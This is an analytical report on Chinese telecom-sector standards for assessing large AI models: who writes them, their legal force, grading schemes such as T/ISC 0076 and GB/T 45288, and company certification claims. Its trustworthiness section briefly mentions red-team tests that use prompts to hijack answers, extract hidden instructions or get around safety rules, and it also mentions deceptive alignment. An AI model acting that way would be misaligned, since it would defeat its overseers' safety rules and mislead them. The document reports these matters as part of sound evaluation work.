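# Chinese telecom-sector standards for evaluating large AI models: the CCSA and CAICT assessment series

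## Who writes the standards and what force they have

The large-model assessment series is a set of Chinese standards and drafts for testing AI models, covering model development, capability, deployment and trustworthiness. Its Chinese title, 《大规模预训练模型技术和应用评估方法》, means roughly "assessment methods for large-scale pre-trained model technology and application". The series comes from two organisations. In the China Communications Standards Association (CCSA), telecom and internet companies and research institutes draft technical standards together. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, helps write standards and tests products against them.

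A large model is an AI model that a developer first trains on very large amounts of general data, such as internet text, and then adapts to many tasks. The models behind chatbots are familiar examples. Chinese standards often call large models "large-scale pre-trained models", where "pre-trained" refers to the first round of training.

An evaluation standard specifies what to measure, how to measure it and what result counts as a pass. For a customer-service chatbot, it might list accuracy as one indicator, prescribe a set of questions and a way of scoring the answers, and set a minimum score. Without such rules, two testers can easily reach opposite verdicts on the same product. A test of whether a product meets a standard's requirements is called a conformity assessment. A product can pass one and still be worse than its competitors, because the test compares it with the standard and not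 with other products.

### The organisations and their connections

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees China's telecom and electronics industries and approves their industry standards. Until 1997 the government did nearly all the work on telecom standards itself, from planning and funding to drafting and publication. CCSA was founded in 2002, mainly so that companies would lead this work, according to Zhao (2018) in *China Communication Standards Association (CCSA)*. Since then CCSA has proposed an annual list of projects and written the drafts, while the government has approved the list and published the finished standards. Only organisations can join CCSA, and in 2017 about three quarters of its members were manufacturers and about 7 percent were internet companies.

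CCSA had plenty of experience with conformity tests before it turned to large models. Zhao lists 23 of its test specifications, nearly all for network protocols and mobile phones. These are easier to test than large models because a phone either follows a protocol or does not. A large model can give different answers to the same question, and someone has to judge how good each answer is.

CAICT is closer to the ministry. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018) describes it as subordinate to MIIT and gives its earlier name, the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research. The AI section of CAICT's *产品服务导册* (2021), a catalogue of its products and services, lists standards drafting under "consulting" and "trusted AI" assessments under "testing and certification". CAICT thus drafts standards, tests products against them, and issues or sells the assessments.

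The brochure gives no prices, but one public contract shows CAICT doing paid assessment work, though not on large models. Liuzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *柳州市中小企业数字化转型试点城市企业数字化水平评测及试点城市验收* (2025) commits the city to pay a consortium that includes CAICT 2.498 million yuan to assess how far local small and medium-sized companies have digitalised.

CAICT presents this combination of roles as a strength, and describes itself as the only platform in China that links research, standards, trials, certification and industry promotion across the whole information and communications sector. Combining the roles can help, because people who run tests learn quickly which requirements are vague or impossible to check. But an institute that issues assessments also benefits when many companies want them, so it may prefer requirements that most applicants can meet. The brochure describes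 no separation between the staff who draft the standards and the staff who run the tests, but a sales brochure is unlikely to mention one even if it exists.

The fourth organisation is the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), through which CAICT recruits companies for its tests. According to Luong and Arnold's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (2021), a group led by four government bodies, including MIIT, founded the alliance in October 2017. CAICT lists the founding among its own achievements in its brochure. Luong and Arnold found 567 named members on the alliance's list in 2020, including 511 companies. The alliance is officially market-driven, but government bodies and state-owned enterprises held nearly half of the vice-chair seats, and Luong and Arnold conclude that its activities probably follow the central government's priorities.

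In December 2024 MIIT added its own AI standards committee, MIIT/TC1. Its remit includes model evaluation, large language models and AI risk management, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024). The 41 founding members included staff of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, all of which develop large models. These companies therefore have a say in the standards for testing their own products. This is common in technical standardization because companies have much of the expertise, but it is relevant when one of them announces a good result.

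CCSA has a parallel committee for AI, TC602, which divides the work with MIIT/TC1 roughly by stage. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, describes this division in *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization*, its report on AIIA's April 2026 meeting. TC602 does the early research, in 14 working groups. Mature results then either feed into an industry standard through MIIT/TC1 or become an association standard issued by CCSA.

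The organisations also share people. MIIT/TC1's secretary general, Wei Kai, is listed under CAICT as a contributor to the World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025), a report on AI standards worldwide. CCSA's chairman, Wen Ku, is an adviser to MIIT/TC1, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*. Former MIIT vice-ministers chair the strategic committees of both CCSA and AIIA, according to SESEC's *CCSA Sets Key Work Directions for 2026* and *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*. Support from CCSA, CAICT and AIIA for the same test therefore does not amount to three independent endorsements.

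### From proposal to a YD/T number

A communications industry standard carries a number that begins with YD/T. The path to that number follows general rules from China's market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). They are in SAMR's *行业标准管理办法* (2023), the Measures on industry standards, which took effect on 1 June 2024. There are normally seven steps:

1. **Proposal.** The ministry checks whether a recommended national standard, or a plan for a related standard, already exists. If so, it must turn the project down. MIIT also puts its project lists out for comment. One of them, MIIT's *2025年第三批行业标准制修订计划（征求意见稿）* (2025), opens with a section on AI.
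2. **Drafting.** The drafters have to avoid overlap and conflict with existing national and industry standards. Foreign-invested companies have the right to take part on equal terms with domestic ones.
3. **Consultation.** The draft goes out for public comment, generally for at least 30 days.
4. **Technical review.** The ministry hands the revised draft to a standards committee or an expert panel. Nobody who drafted the standard may carry out its technical review.
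5. **Numbering.** The standard receives the sector's code, "/T" for "recommended", a serial number and the year. YD is the code for communications.
6. **Approval.** The ministry approves the standard and announces its publication.
7. **Record.** Within 60 days, and before the standard takes effect, the ministry sends the final text to the national standardization authority.

The ban in step 4 applies to individual drafters and does not clearly stop a colleague from the same institute from reviewing the text. No article of the Measures covers who may later sell tests against the standard. CAICT's double role is therefore compatible with the procedure.

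Under another provision of the Measures, ministries should not make industry standards for technical requirements that cut across departments and sectors. A bank, a hospital and a phone company may all use the same large model, so it is not obvious where a communications standard should end and a national one begin. Once a corresponding national standard takes effect, the ministry has to withdraw its industry standard.

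The Measures also give ministries a general duty to promote openness, but SAMR only "encourages" them to put the full text of standards on the national standards platform. This may partly explain why outsiders often learn of an assessment from a press release before they can read the standard behind it.

### What each kind of document obliges a company to do

Most of the documents in this field create no legal duty by themselves. The broadcasting regulator's rules on standards, *广播电视和网络视听标准化管理办法*, restate the general scheme, under which national standards can be mandatory or recommended, industry standards are recommended, and associations make group standards.

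| Document | Code | Who issues it | What a company has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | No final number | Nobody yet | Nothing, and the requirements may still change |
| Group standard | T/ | An association, such as CCSA | Nothing, unless the company adopts it or signs a contract that requires it |
| Industry standard | YD/T in communications | MIIT | The same, unless a law, regulation or State Council decision makes it compulsory |
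| Recommended national standard | GB/T | The national standardization authority | The same, although it takes precedence over an industry standard on the same subject |

These levels differ mostly in authority and reach. A YD/T standard has gone through public consultation and has a ministry's approval, which may matter a good deal to a state-owned customer. That customer can write the standard into a tender, which gives bidders a commercial reason to comply even though the law does not require it.

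Several voluntary standards can cover similar topics. For example, the Internet Society of China, a separate association from CCSA, has its own group standard on technical requirements and testing methods for large-scale pre-trained models. That standard, *人工智能 大规模预训练模型总体技术要求及评估方法* (T/ISC 0076—2025), took effect on 14 April 2025. When a company says its model "meets the standard", readers need to know which standard, and preferably which edition.

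SAMR's Measures also bar drafters of industry standards from including rules on qualifications, licensing, certification or official approval. A YD/T standard can therefore describe how to test a large model, but it cannot require a developer to hold a CAICT certificate. These limits do not rule out voluntary certificates. CCSA (2024) explained the limits in a newsletter that also carried news of the first certificate for a database that conformed to a group standard.

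### The compulsory filing of public AI services

A company's right to open a chatbot to the public depends on a procedure under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, not on passing a CAICT assessment. Since August 2023, national rules have required a security assessment and a filing from providers of public generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A lighter registration procedure applies to services that call a model another company has already filed.

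The filing takes enough work that one local government pays for help with it. *徐汇区大模型备案、登记咨询及算法安全测评服务竞争性磋商文件* (2025), a tender from the New Industrialization Promotion Office of Shanghai's Xuhui District, sets a budget of 1.25 million yuan for training, advice on filing and registration, and regular algorithm safety tests for local large-model companies. The office wanted every company that has to file to do so.

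Both procedures may require a developer to test its model and document the results. But a company that skips a voluntary assessment only misses out on a certificate that might have impressed customers, while one that skips a required filing breaks the rules for offering its service. A model can be filed without a CAICT assessment, and a developer whose model earns a good CAICT grade may still need to file it.

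### The 2024 guidelines and the count in 2026

The government's plan for AI standards is in the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which MIIT issued with CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Standardization Administration of China. The guidelines divide AI standards into seven areas, from basic terms to safety and governance, and list large models as one of twelve "key technologies".

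For large models, the guidelines call for technical requirements for training, inference (running a finished model) and deployment. They name four kinds of standard: general technical requirements, evaluation metrics and methods, assessments of how mature a provider's services are, and evaluation of the content that models generate. The Chinese original, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南* (2024), also lists large speech models under speech technology, and platforms that offer models as a service under intelligent services. The guidelines list subjects but contain no test questions, scores or pass marks, so the drafters of individual standards still have much to decide.

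MIIT and its partners also set three numerical targets for 2026:

- more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI;
- more than 1,000 companies that promote and apply AI standards;
- Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards.

On 26 August 2026 MIIT vice-minister Xin Guobin told a press conference that China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards, as Xinhua's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026) reports. This figure may not be comparable with the target, though it is almost four times as large. The target covers new standards at national and industry level, while Xinhua's report gives no breakdown of Xin's figure by level or year. The English version, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), says "so far", which suggests a running total that could include standards from before 2024.

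In April 2026, a few months before Xin's figure, Wei Kai counted 23 industry standards already issued and another 261 in early research or at the proposal stage, in a progress report on MIIT/TC1 cited by SESEC. Unless MIIT approved a very large batch over the summer, most of Xin's 200 must be national standards, industry standards from outside the committee, or group standards. China may well have more than 50 new national and industry standards by now, but Xin's total is not enough to confirm this or to determine how many of the 200 deal with large models.

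## The large-model assessment series: its parts and how a model is graded

The number of the assessment series' fourth part suggests that the series dates from 2022 or earlier. The Internet Society of China's standard on large models, T/ISC 0076—2025, lists that part, on trustworthiness, as AIIA/PG 0074-2022 in its references. The prefix suggests that this edition of Part 4 is a document of AIIA, the industry alliance, rather than a group standard (coded T/) or an industry standard (coded YD/T). CCSA may have an edition under another number.

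In December 2023, CAICT and SenseTime, a Chinese AI company with its own large models, published *大模型可信赖研究报告*, a research report on trustworthy large models. According to the report, CAICT "started" the series, which was to cover the development, deployment and application of large models. The report calls Part 4 China's first trustworthiness standard for large models. "Started" is an odd word to use in December 2023 for a series with a part numbered 2022. Perhaps only Part 4 was ready by then, or perhaps the number gives the year the project opened.

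T/ISC 0076 requires large-model systems to meet four chapters of Part 4, so Part 4 was in use by March 2025. Neither document lists a title, number or status for any other part.

### A possible outline of the parts

A more detailed outline, probably of the same series, comes from Sichuan province. Sichuan Big Data Industry Federation's *AI 大模型应用能力成熟度评价标准* (2024) is a group standard on how mature a large model's applications are. Its definitions divide the assessment of large models into areas that closely match the reported scope of CAICT's series:

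| Area | What the assessor looks at | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Model development | Data management and processing, training, model management, deployment | 16 sub-areas, over 60 items |
| Model capability | Language, vision, speech and cross-modal functions, plus performance and service | 8 areas, over 30 items |
| Model operation | Data processing and feedback, fine-tuning, compression and testing, hosting, platform support | 5 dimensions |
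| Model application | Tasks, scenarios and industries covered, plus service | 3 areas, 9 sub-areas, nearly 40 items |
| Security and trustworthiness | Safety, compliance, autonomy and trustworthiness over the model's whole life | No count given |

The federation took these definitions from specifications, white papers and industry reports by government departments and internet companies. It does not name CAICT or the series as a source, so the link is an inference. Baidu contributed to the 2023 report and helped draft the Sichuan standard, which makes borrowing more plausible.

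The item counts give an idea of breadth, but not of how hard any item is to pass. The best guides to difficulty are related documents that CAICT or its staff helped write, though none of them contains the series' own levels or pass marks.

### Development and operation

For development and operation, an assessor mainly inspects tools and procedures. T/ISC 0076, which CAICT drafted with 21 other organisations, has a chapter of such requirements. A system must support at least two types of computing chip, at least one deep learning framework (the software in which developers build and train models) and at least one way of resuming training after an interruption. The standard recommends, but does not require, comparing the model with a baseline and analysing its errors. Two developers could meet all the mandatory requirements and still produce models of very different quality.

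Anyone can read T/ISC 0076, but its data requirements consist almost entirely of references to another AIIA document, AIIA/PG 0141-2024, and its trustworthiness requirements refer to Part 4 in the same way. A reader who has only the Internet Society's text cannot tell what a developer has to do to meet these requirements.

In a document outside the assessment series, CAICT staff have shown how they turn features into levels. *A method for evaluating the capabilities of large language models* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2024) proposes a grading scheme for large models on hybrid clouds, which combine, for example, a company's private servers with a public cloud service. It is an Internet-Draft, a temporary working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expired in April 2025.

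The scheme has 23 graded indicators, of which 19 have three levels and four have two. These are some examples:

| Indicator | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application scenarios | 1 basic model, 1 industry model, 3 scenario models | 2 basic, 2 industry, 5 scenario models | 3 basic, 3 industry, 10 scenario models |
| Arranging training tasks | Basic settings and a visual display of tasks | Several distributed training methods and visual task planning | Several tuning strategies and targeted training on abnormal data |
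| Model evaluation | Evaluation on several dimensions, with custom indicators | Visual comparison of results and evaluation reports | None |
| Security of the model service | Review of training data, checks on model files, encryption | Secure training methods and an emergency plan | Simulated attacks and detection of false output |

A product reaches a higher level mostly by offering more features. In the model evaluation row, for example, a supplier earns credit for having an evaluation tool, whatever results it produces. In principle, a supplier could reach the top level with a model that gets most questions wrong. The scheme grades the platform around the model far more than the model, which may be reasonable for a customer who wants to buy a platform and choose the models later.

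The kind of evidence required is also mostly unspecified. Nearly every level begins with "supports", which an assessor could check with a live demonstration, a test or a product manual. But for product delivery and updates, Li and colleagues call for a document review. That item has no levels, and neither do the requirements on operating support and customer rights.

Li and colleagues also give no rule for combining the indicators into an overall level, and the choice of rule can change the result. Suppose a product reaches level 3 on four of the five cloud infrastructure indicators but only level 1 on the fifth, network capability. Averaging the five levels gives 2.6, which rounds up to level 3, but taking the lowest gives level 1. A customer who sees only the overall level would need to know which rule the assessor used.

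### Capability, with a worked example

Capability assessments are closest to what most people mean by testing a model, and they seem to have dominated early certification. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an outside survey of Chinese AI safety work, describes certificates that a laboratory under MIIT had issued to some leading developers. The tests for these certificates mainly covered capabilities. Concordia AI does not say which standard the laboratory used.

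T/ISC 0076 contains a full procedure for this kind of test and limits it to the model itself. The assessor decides what kind of model to test, picks the capabilities and tasks, then the indicators, then the test data and a scoring method, and finally combines the results. The main capabilities are understanding, generation and reasoning, with a further group of safety items. A separate national standard from SAMR and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), also has indicators for understanding and generation.

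The Internet Society works through an example in an annex. It is an illustration within T/ISC 0076, and the series may calculate its results differently. The model in the example works in customer service for a telecom company and has two tasks:

1. **Recognising what the customer wants.** Each test item contains a customer's question and a list of possible intentions. The model picks one, and gets 1 point if it matches the expected answer and 0 if it does not. It gets 1,150 of 1,352 items right, or about 85 percent.
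2. **Assigning the question to a business area.** Here the model is right 93 percent of the time.

The assessor turns the percentages into scores of 85 and 93. Business needs and expert judgement determine the weights, which are 0.6 for the first task and 0.4 for the second. The overall score is the weighted average:

(85 × 0.6 + 93 × 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 88.2

With the weights reversed, the same model would score 89.8 instead of 88.2. The difference is small because the two results are close together, but it would determine whether the model passed if the pass mark were 89. The annex has no pass mark and does not convert the score into a level.

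The decimal place also suggests more precision than the test has. If the 1,352 items are a random sample of real customer questions, the 85 percent has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. Two models with scores of 88.2 and 88.9 could easily swap ranks on a new set of questions. The annex does not discuss sampling error.

Accuracy works well here because each question has one expected answer. For open-ended tasks, T/ISC 0076 often uses BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much the model's wording overlaps with a reference text. BLEU comes from machine translation, where overlap is a rough but useful sign of quality. But the telecom annex also uses both measures for mobile network planning, including where to place base stations and how to angle antennas. A plan with one badly wrong angle could share nearly all its words with the reference and score very well.

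Human assessors can catch some of these mistakes. They rate answers from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, usefulness and coherence, and give an overall mark. An answer gets an overall 4 if it is mostly correct with only minor errors, and a 3 if it has errors on key points. The assessor can then combine the human ratings with the automatic scores using another set of weights. T/ISC 0076 does not fix these weights either, so two laboratories could follow the standard and get different totals for the same model.

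The choice of questions is similarly open. The annex on test data lists public collections such as C-Eval, which has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, and GSM8K, which has about 8,500 primary-school mathematics problems. Public questions make results easier to reproduce, but they can end up in a model's training data, and many of the older sets are now too easy for the strongest models. Industry test sets are mostly private, which protects them from leaking but prevents outsiders from checking the quality of the questions.

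### Application

An application assessment measures how widely and how well customers can use a model. The Sichuan standard defines this area by four dimensions (tasks, scenarios, industries and service) and bases its whole method on them. If the definitions do come from CAICT's series, the method suggests what CAICT's application part might involve, although the federation may have written the details itself.

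The task dimension is close to a capability test. It covers 25 kinds of task, from text classification to video generation, and the assessor runs the model on test data for each. The scenario dimension divides the number of scenarios the model can handle by the total number on the assessor's list, so whoever draws up the list has a large influence on the result. A model that handles 30 of 40 scenarios has a coverage of 75 percent, but if the assessor splits the ten it can't handle into 20 narrower scenarios, coverage drops to 60 percent.

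The industry dimension measures the model less directly. Its indicators include the share of companies in an industry that use or are testing large models, the number of successful deployments, user satisfaction and return on investment. A supplier with an average model but a large sales force and long-standing customers could score higher on several of these than a start-up with a better model. The indicators can still be useful to a buyer, because a record of working deployments lowers the risk of a purchase, but they are a poor measure of what the model can do.

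For service, the assessor examines the product and the company behind it, including how easily a customer can install the model and connect it to other software. The Sichuan Big Data Industry Federation combines measurements with expert reviews and user feedback, so part of the result depends on opinion.

Some of its instructions are also hard to apply. To check a model's stability, the assessor should find the system's equilibrium point and choose a Lyapunov function, a mathematical tool engineers use to show that a system, such as an aircraft's controls, returns to balance after a disturbance. A chatbot has no obvious equilibrium point, and the standard gives no method for finding one.

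### Trustworthiness

In December 2023 SenseTime and CAICT understood trustworthiness as six goals: reliability, robustness, security, fairness, accountability and explainability. They applied these to four layers of a large-model system:

- **Framework:** the software and computing environment in which the model runs. The risks include software flaws, theft of model files and interrupted training. Scans for known flaws, access controls and encryption are among the remedies.
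- **Data:** training material from unclear sources, personal information, bias, and "poisoned" data that an attacker has planted. Developers can review sources, remove sensitive information and search for suspicious samples.
- **Model:** attacks through prompts, unstable answers and unfair decisions.
- **Generated content:** false or harmful output, and content that nobody can trace back to its source. The remedies include automatic filters, human review and digital watermarks.

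The model layer has the clearest tests. For security, testers write prompts meant to hijack the model's answer, extract its hidden instructions or get around its safety rules. For robustness, they add typing errors, synonyms or irrelevant text and check whether the answer stays the same. For fairness, they change an attribute such as age, sex or nationality and compare the answers. All three kinds of test produce evidence about the model's behaviour, and a second laboratory could repeat them.

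Many of the other measures concern the developer's process. SenseTime and CAICT recommend design reviews before training, approval procedures for data collection, a body that handles complaints, and records of human content checks. An assessor would verify most of these from documents. Such procedures can prevent harm, but even a well-kept complaints log does not measure how often the model produces objectionable output.

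The 2023 report shows how CAICT and several companies thought about the subject, but it is not the text of Part 4. Its appendix presents trustworthiness products and practices from SenseTime, Ant Group, Alibaba and Baidu, which all had an interest in a definition that matched what they already did. T/ISC 0076 cites four chapters of Part 4, which cover infrastructure, data, models and services. The Internet Society lists the safety of generated content as a fifth area but cites no chapter for it. Part 4 may deal with content under services, or its drafters may have given content less space in 2022, before chatbots became widely popular.

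The safety items in T/ISC 0076 show how difficult it is to turn these goals into grades. Of the 13 items, 11 have only "supported or not" as their indicator. The other two measure the share of attacks that succeed and the factual accuracy of long answers. For factual accuracy, the standard suggests FActScore, a method that breaks a text into single facts and checks each against a reliable source. A yes-or-no answer makes sense for whether a developer records version numbers, but much less for whether a model can withstand attacks, since nearly every model withstands some and fails against others. The standard does not specify how many failures change the answer to "no".

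The Internet Society limits its capability tests to the model, but the safety items in the same list include the developer's version records, its activity logs and the steps it took to ensure fairness during design and training. A model could gain two of these "yes" marks because its developer keeps good records.

SenseTime and CAICT wrote that standards for testing large models were still scarce and that assessors lacked sound tools and methods for judging the quality of generated content. They also raised the possibility of "deceptive" alignment, in which a model learns to satisfy its training signal without adopting the intended values, but treated it as a problem for future research.

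None of the six goals deals directly with keeping a model under human control, although CAICT had warned of catastrophic results from loss of control a month earlier in its paper on governing large models, according to Concordia AI. In spring 2024 the MIIT laboratory's certification tests did not yet focus on values. Concordia AI reported that a new round of evaluations called Fangsheng would include value alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour fits human values.

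## Which companies were assessed and how the results were received

Companies that build large models in China regularly announce good results from CAICT tests, but none of the results in the table below is a documented grade under the assessment series. Most come from separate CAICT tests, such as those for code models or cloud platforms. A company could still hold a grade that it hasn't publicised.

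| Company | Product | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and 360 | One large model each | December 2023 | Passed a conformity assessment by CESI, another institute under MIIT |
| Alibaba | Tongyi Lingma, a coding assistant | June 2024 | Grade 4+ in CAICT's code model evaluation |
| Baidu | Wenxin 4.5 and Wenxin X1 | First quarter of 2025 | First places in the Fangsheng ranking |
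| SenseTime | SenseNova, a multimodal model | 2025 | Grade 4+ in CAICT's multimodal evaluation |
| SenseTime | SenseCore, a cloud platform | No date given | Grade 5A from CAICT |
| China Telecom | Tianyi Cloud's Xirang all-in-one machine | March 2025 | Passed three CAICT product tests |
| Huawei, iFlytek and China Mobile | Pangu, Spark and Jiutian | By December 2025 | Checked in practical use under the national standard |
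| Huawei | Huawei Cloud's model service | June 2026 | Passed CAICT's token-service assessment |
| Autohome | Cangjie, a model for car buyers | No date given | Certificate from a CAICT laboratory |

China Unicom, the third state telecom operator, has no result in the table, and Tencent has only one, from CESI. The table also contains no failures or low grades. Companies announced many of these results themselves, and they have little reason to publicise a test they failed. Without knowing how many applied and how many passed, readers cannot tell how selective a test is.

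### What a top grade covers

SenseNova received a 4+, the highest grade, in the first round of CAICT's evaluation of multimodal models, which handle images, sound or video as well as text. According to SenseTime's *A First in China*, more than 60 organisations developed the standard, which has over 30 indicators in four modules: core capabilities, comprehension, generation and specialised tests. SenseTime also reports that SenseNova did well on industry coverage, adaptability to scenarios, variety of applications and ease of use. These criteria are similar to the application area in the Sichuan outline, so CAICT may have reused part of the series' design.

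SenseTime gives no score for any indicator. It presents the grade as proof of "industry-leading reasoning capabilities", although reasoning is not one of the four modules. The comprehension tests may include some reasoning, but readers cannot tell how much it counted toward the grade.

Alibaba's 4+ comes from a different test and standard from SenseNova's, so it does not show that Tongyi Lingma is as good as SenseNova. Alibaba Cloud Native's *Inside Alibaba Cloud's Tongyi Lingma*, an interview with the product's lead, describes thousands of test cases covering general performance, specialised performance and maturity. The product lead says that the assessment revealed many things to improve. None of the other companies comes as close to publishing a weakness, and the comment suggests that a product can have many weaknesses and still get the top grade.

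The scales also vary from test to test. SenseTime's *SenseCore Awarded Industry's First 5A Native AI Cloud Platform Certification* reports that SenseCore's top grade was 5A, in an evaluation that covered the operation, scheduling and monitoring of computing power. A buyer who sees "4+" beside "5A" could easily mistake the 4+ for second best.

### Certificates for single products

A product certificate usually shows that one product, which may not be a model, met one set of requirements. Tianyi Cloud, China Telecom's cloud company, sells a machine that combines hardware and software for running large models on a customer's own premises. The machine passed three CAICT tests: one for lightweight machines, one for machines that both train and run models, and one for complete computing solutions. Tianyi Cloud's *引领人工智能时代，天翼云息壤智算一体机获信通院权威认证* (2025) also advertises a version with models from DeepSeek,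 a separate Chinese developer, but the machine's passes are not grades for those models.

Autohome's certificate is for a model, Cangjie. CTTL, a CAICT testing laboratory, tested it on general abilities, knowledge of the car trade, multimodal abilities, and security and compliance. CTTL used its own test method, FG-Z18-0007-02, which it wrote because existing benchmarks did not adequately cover car buying. It reports that the model "performed well" and met the requirements, but gives no score or pass mark.

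Announcements can also mix several kinds of results. At a September 2024 conference hosted by CCSA and run by CAICT, Tianyi Cloud won awards for customer projects, had a hybrid cloud product listed on a chart of test results, and had several assessments included in another set of results. One assessment was of a model that writes official documents. *上榜可信Bench测试天梯图!天翼云以科技创新引领产业发展* (2024) reports these results as one success. An award for a project is evidence that a customer is using the technology, but it is little evidence of how the model would perform in a controlled test.

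### The Fangsheng ranking

AIIA, the industry alliance, runs the Fangsheng benchmark, which compares models with each other. By April 2025 the alliance had run six rounds and tested more than 200 open and proprietary models, according to Baidu Tech Salon's *Release of the 'Fangsheng' Large Model Benchmark Results (Q1 2025)*. In the first-quarter results, Wenxin 4.5 ranked first for basic abilities and Wenxin X1 first for reasoning.

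Baidu had released both models on 16 March, about two weeks before the quarter ended. A lead in a quarterly ranking can disappear as soon as a competitor releases a better model. Baidu gives no scores, so the size of its models' lead is unknown. It also doesn't mention value alignment, which Concordia AI had expected Fangsheng to test.

### Were the first four models "politically approved"?

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) is under MIIT, like CAICT, but has its own standards and tests for large models. In December 2023 it announced that models from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and the security company 360 had passed its conformity assessment. The news site The Decoder reported this under the headline *China releases first four politically approved language models*.

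The Decoder notes that Baidu's chatbot had launched in August and already had about 100 million users, so the headline is wrong about the release. CESI's assessment therefore cannot have allowed the chatbot onto the market, which depends on a separate filing with the internet regulator. CESI said it aimed to promote the use of generated content in industry and to create a directory of compliant models.

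The word "politically" is harder to dismiss, because CESI assessed safety along with generality and intelligence, and Chinese rules on AI safety cover political content. The foreign interpretation also had some basis in Chinese coverage. In the state-run Global Times, Pan Helin, a professor at Zhejiang University, discussed the assessment as a form of early government regulation. But it is unclear from CESI's three broad headings how many questions were political or whether a model could fail because of them. It would have been more accurate to report that four models had passed a state institute's test that included safety.

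### The national standard, GB/T 45288

CESI later led the drafting of GB/T 45288, a national standard for large models that gives a better idea of how CESI tests them. The standard has five planned parts: general requirements, evaluation, service maturity, computer vision models and multimodal models. The first three had been published by the end of February 2025. CAICT is not among the drafters of the evaluation or service maturity parts.

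The evaluation part, from SAMR and SAC, lists 46 tasks: 30 for understanding and 16 for generation. They range from sorting texts into categories to making videos with sound. A text model is first tested on 12 basic tasks, such as summarising, translating and answering questions. Only models that pass these advance to five "enhanced" tasks: handling long texts, mathematics, understanding code, writing code and producing structured data. The standard sets no pass mark for the basic tasks, so each tester must decide which models advance.

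For many tasks the main metric is again accuracy:

Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Suppose a model has to flag the complaints among 200 customer messages. True positives (TP) are complaints it flags, and true negatives (TN) are other messages it doesn't flag. False positives (FP) are other messages it flags, and false negatives (FN) are complaints it misses.

If only 20 of the 200 messages are complaints, a model that never finds any still gets 180 right, for an accuracy of 90 percent. SAMR and SAC warn about this problem in a note. They also give a formula for recall, TP / (TP + FN), which is zero in this example.

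The tester must use at least 200 items for each ability, run the test three times, and average the results. Averaging reduces random variation in the model's answers, but not the error that comes from which questions the tester chose. With 200 randomly chosen items, a result of 85 percent has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 in the telecom example.

As in T/ISC 0076, human assessors rate other answers from 1 to 5. The eight dimensions include truthfulness and harmfulness. An overall 3 describes an answer that is mostly incorrect or untrue, so the scale is more generous than it looks. On harmfulness, a model gets a 5 if it strictly refuses all potentially harmful requests. Harmful content includes violence, discrimination and anything contrary to China's "socialist core values", so the standard treats political content as one part of the harmfulness dimension.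 The 2025 text makes it more likely that CESI used the same criterion in 2023, but does not prove it.

The text also appears to contain a drafting mistake. The overview table defines "expanding" a text as adding detail and "continuing" it as writing what comes next, but the detailed sections reverse these definitions. Two laboratories could therefore set different tasks under the same name.

The evaluation part of GB/T 45288 deals only with the model, while the CAICT series also covers how a developer builds, runs and sells it. The service part is closer to the series in that respect. In *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Standardization Administration of China sets out maturity levels for model platforms, customisation and operation, with rules for weights, calculation and the final level. The levels and pass marks for the CAICT series are not public. Outsiders can therefore check a claim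 against the text of GB/T 45288, and criticise the text itself, far more easily than they can with the series.

### Use in sales and procurement

Testers have used the national standard to draw up a "white list" of mainstream models that helps state-owned companies choose suppliers, according to a market regulator official cited in Science and Technology Daily's *我国首部大模型国家标准实施* (2025). The official also said that testers had checked Huawei's Pangu, iFlytek's Spark and China Mobile's Jiutian in practical settings, which does not mean that the three are on the list. A place on the list could be worth more to a supplier than a high grade because it directly affects who is considered for a contract.

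By December 2025, testers had completed more than 1,000 evaluation tasks and called models over 950,000 times, or very roughly 950 calls per task. A full test of one ability takes at least 600 calls, assuming one call for each of the 200 items and three runs of the test. The average task therefore probably covered one or two abilities, not the whole standard.

Companies present CAICT's results to buyers in a similar way. Tianyi Cloud describes one of its three tests as a reference for customers choosing a secure, ready-to-use system. In an interview, Alibaba Cloud Native calls CAICT's standard the national benchmark for code models and claims productivity gains of 10 to 15 percent for customers. Those gains are Alibaba's own figures and are not presented as a finding of CAICT's test. Buyers who care about productivity would learn more from a trial with their own programmers.

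### Companies that help write the tests

Every company in the table except Autohome helped draft the evaluation part of GB/T 45288, either directly or through a subsidiary. That includes all four companies whose models had passed CESI's assessment in 2023. CAICT has similar ties to the companies it tests. According to Tianyi Cloud's *为行业规范化发展赋能，天翼云获颁智算工程平台标准参编证书* (2024), CAICT gave the company a certificate in July 2024 for helping to write a standard for AI computing platforms. Less than a year later, Tianyi Cloud's machine passed the three CAICT tests, though the company does not link them to that standard.

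SenseTime and CAICT also share the copyright to their 2023 report on trustworthy models, which came out before CAICT gave SenseNova its top grade. Different institutes within CAICT handled the report and the grade, which makes the grading somewhat independent, but less so than if a separate organisation had done it.

This arrangement is open to objection even if no one cheats. Companies naturally suggest indicators they already measure and do well on. They also learn what a test will reward before start-ups outside the drafting group do. CAICT's interest in attracting applicants adds to the problem. On the page announcing Autohome's certificate, CTTL also invited other car-service companies to help research new standards.

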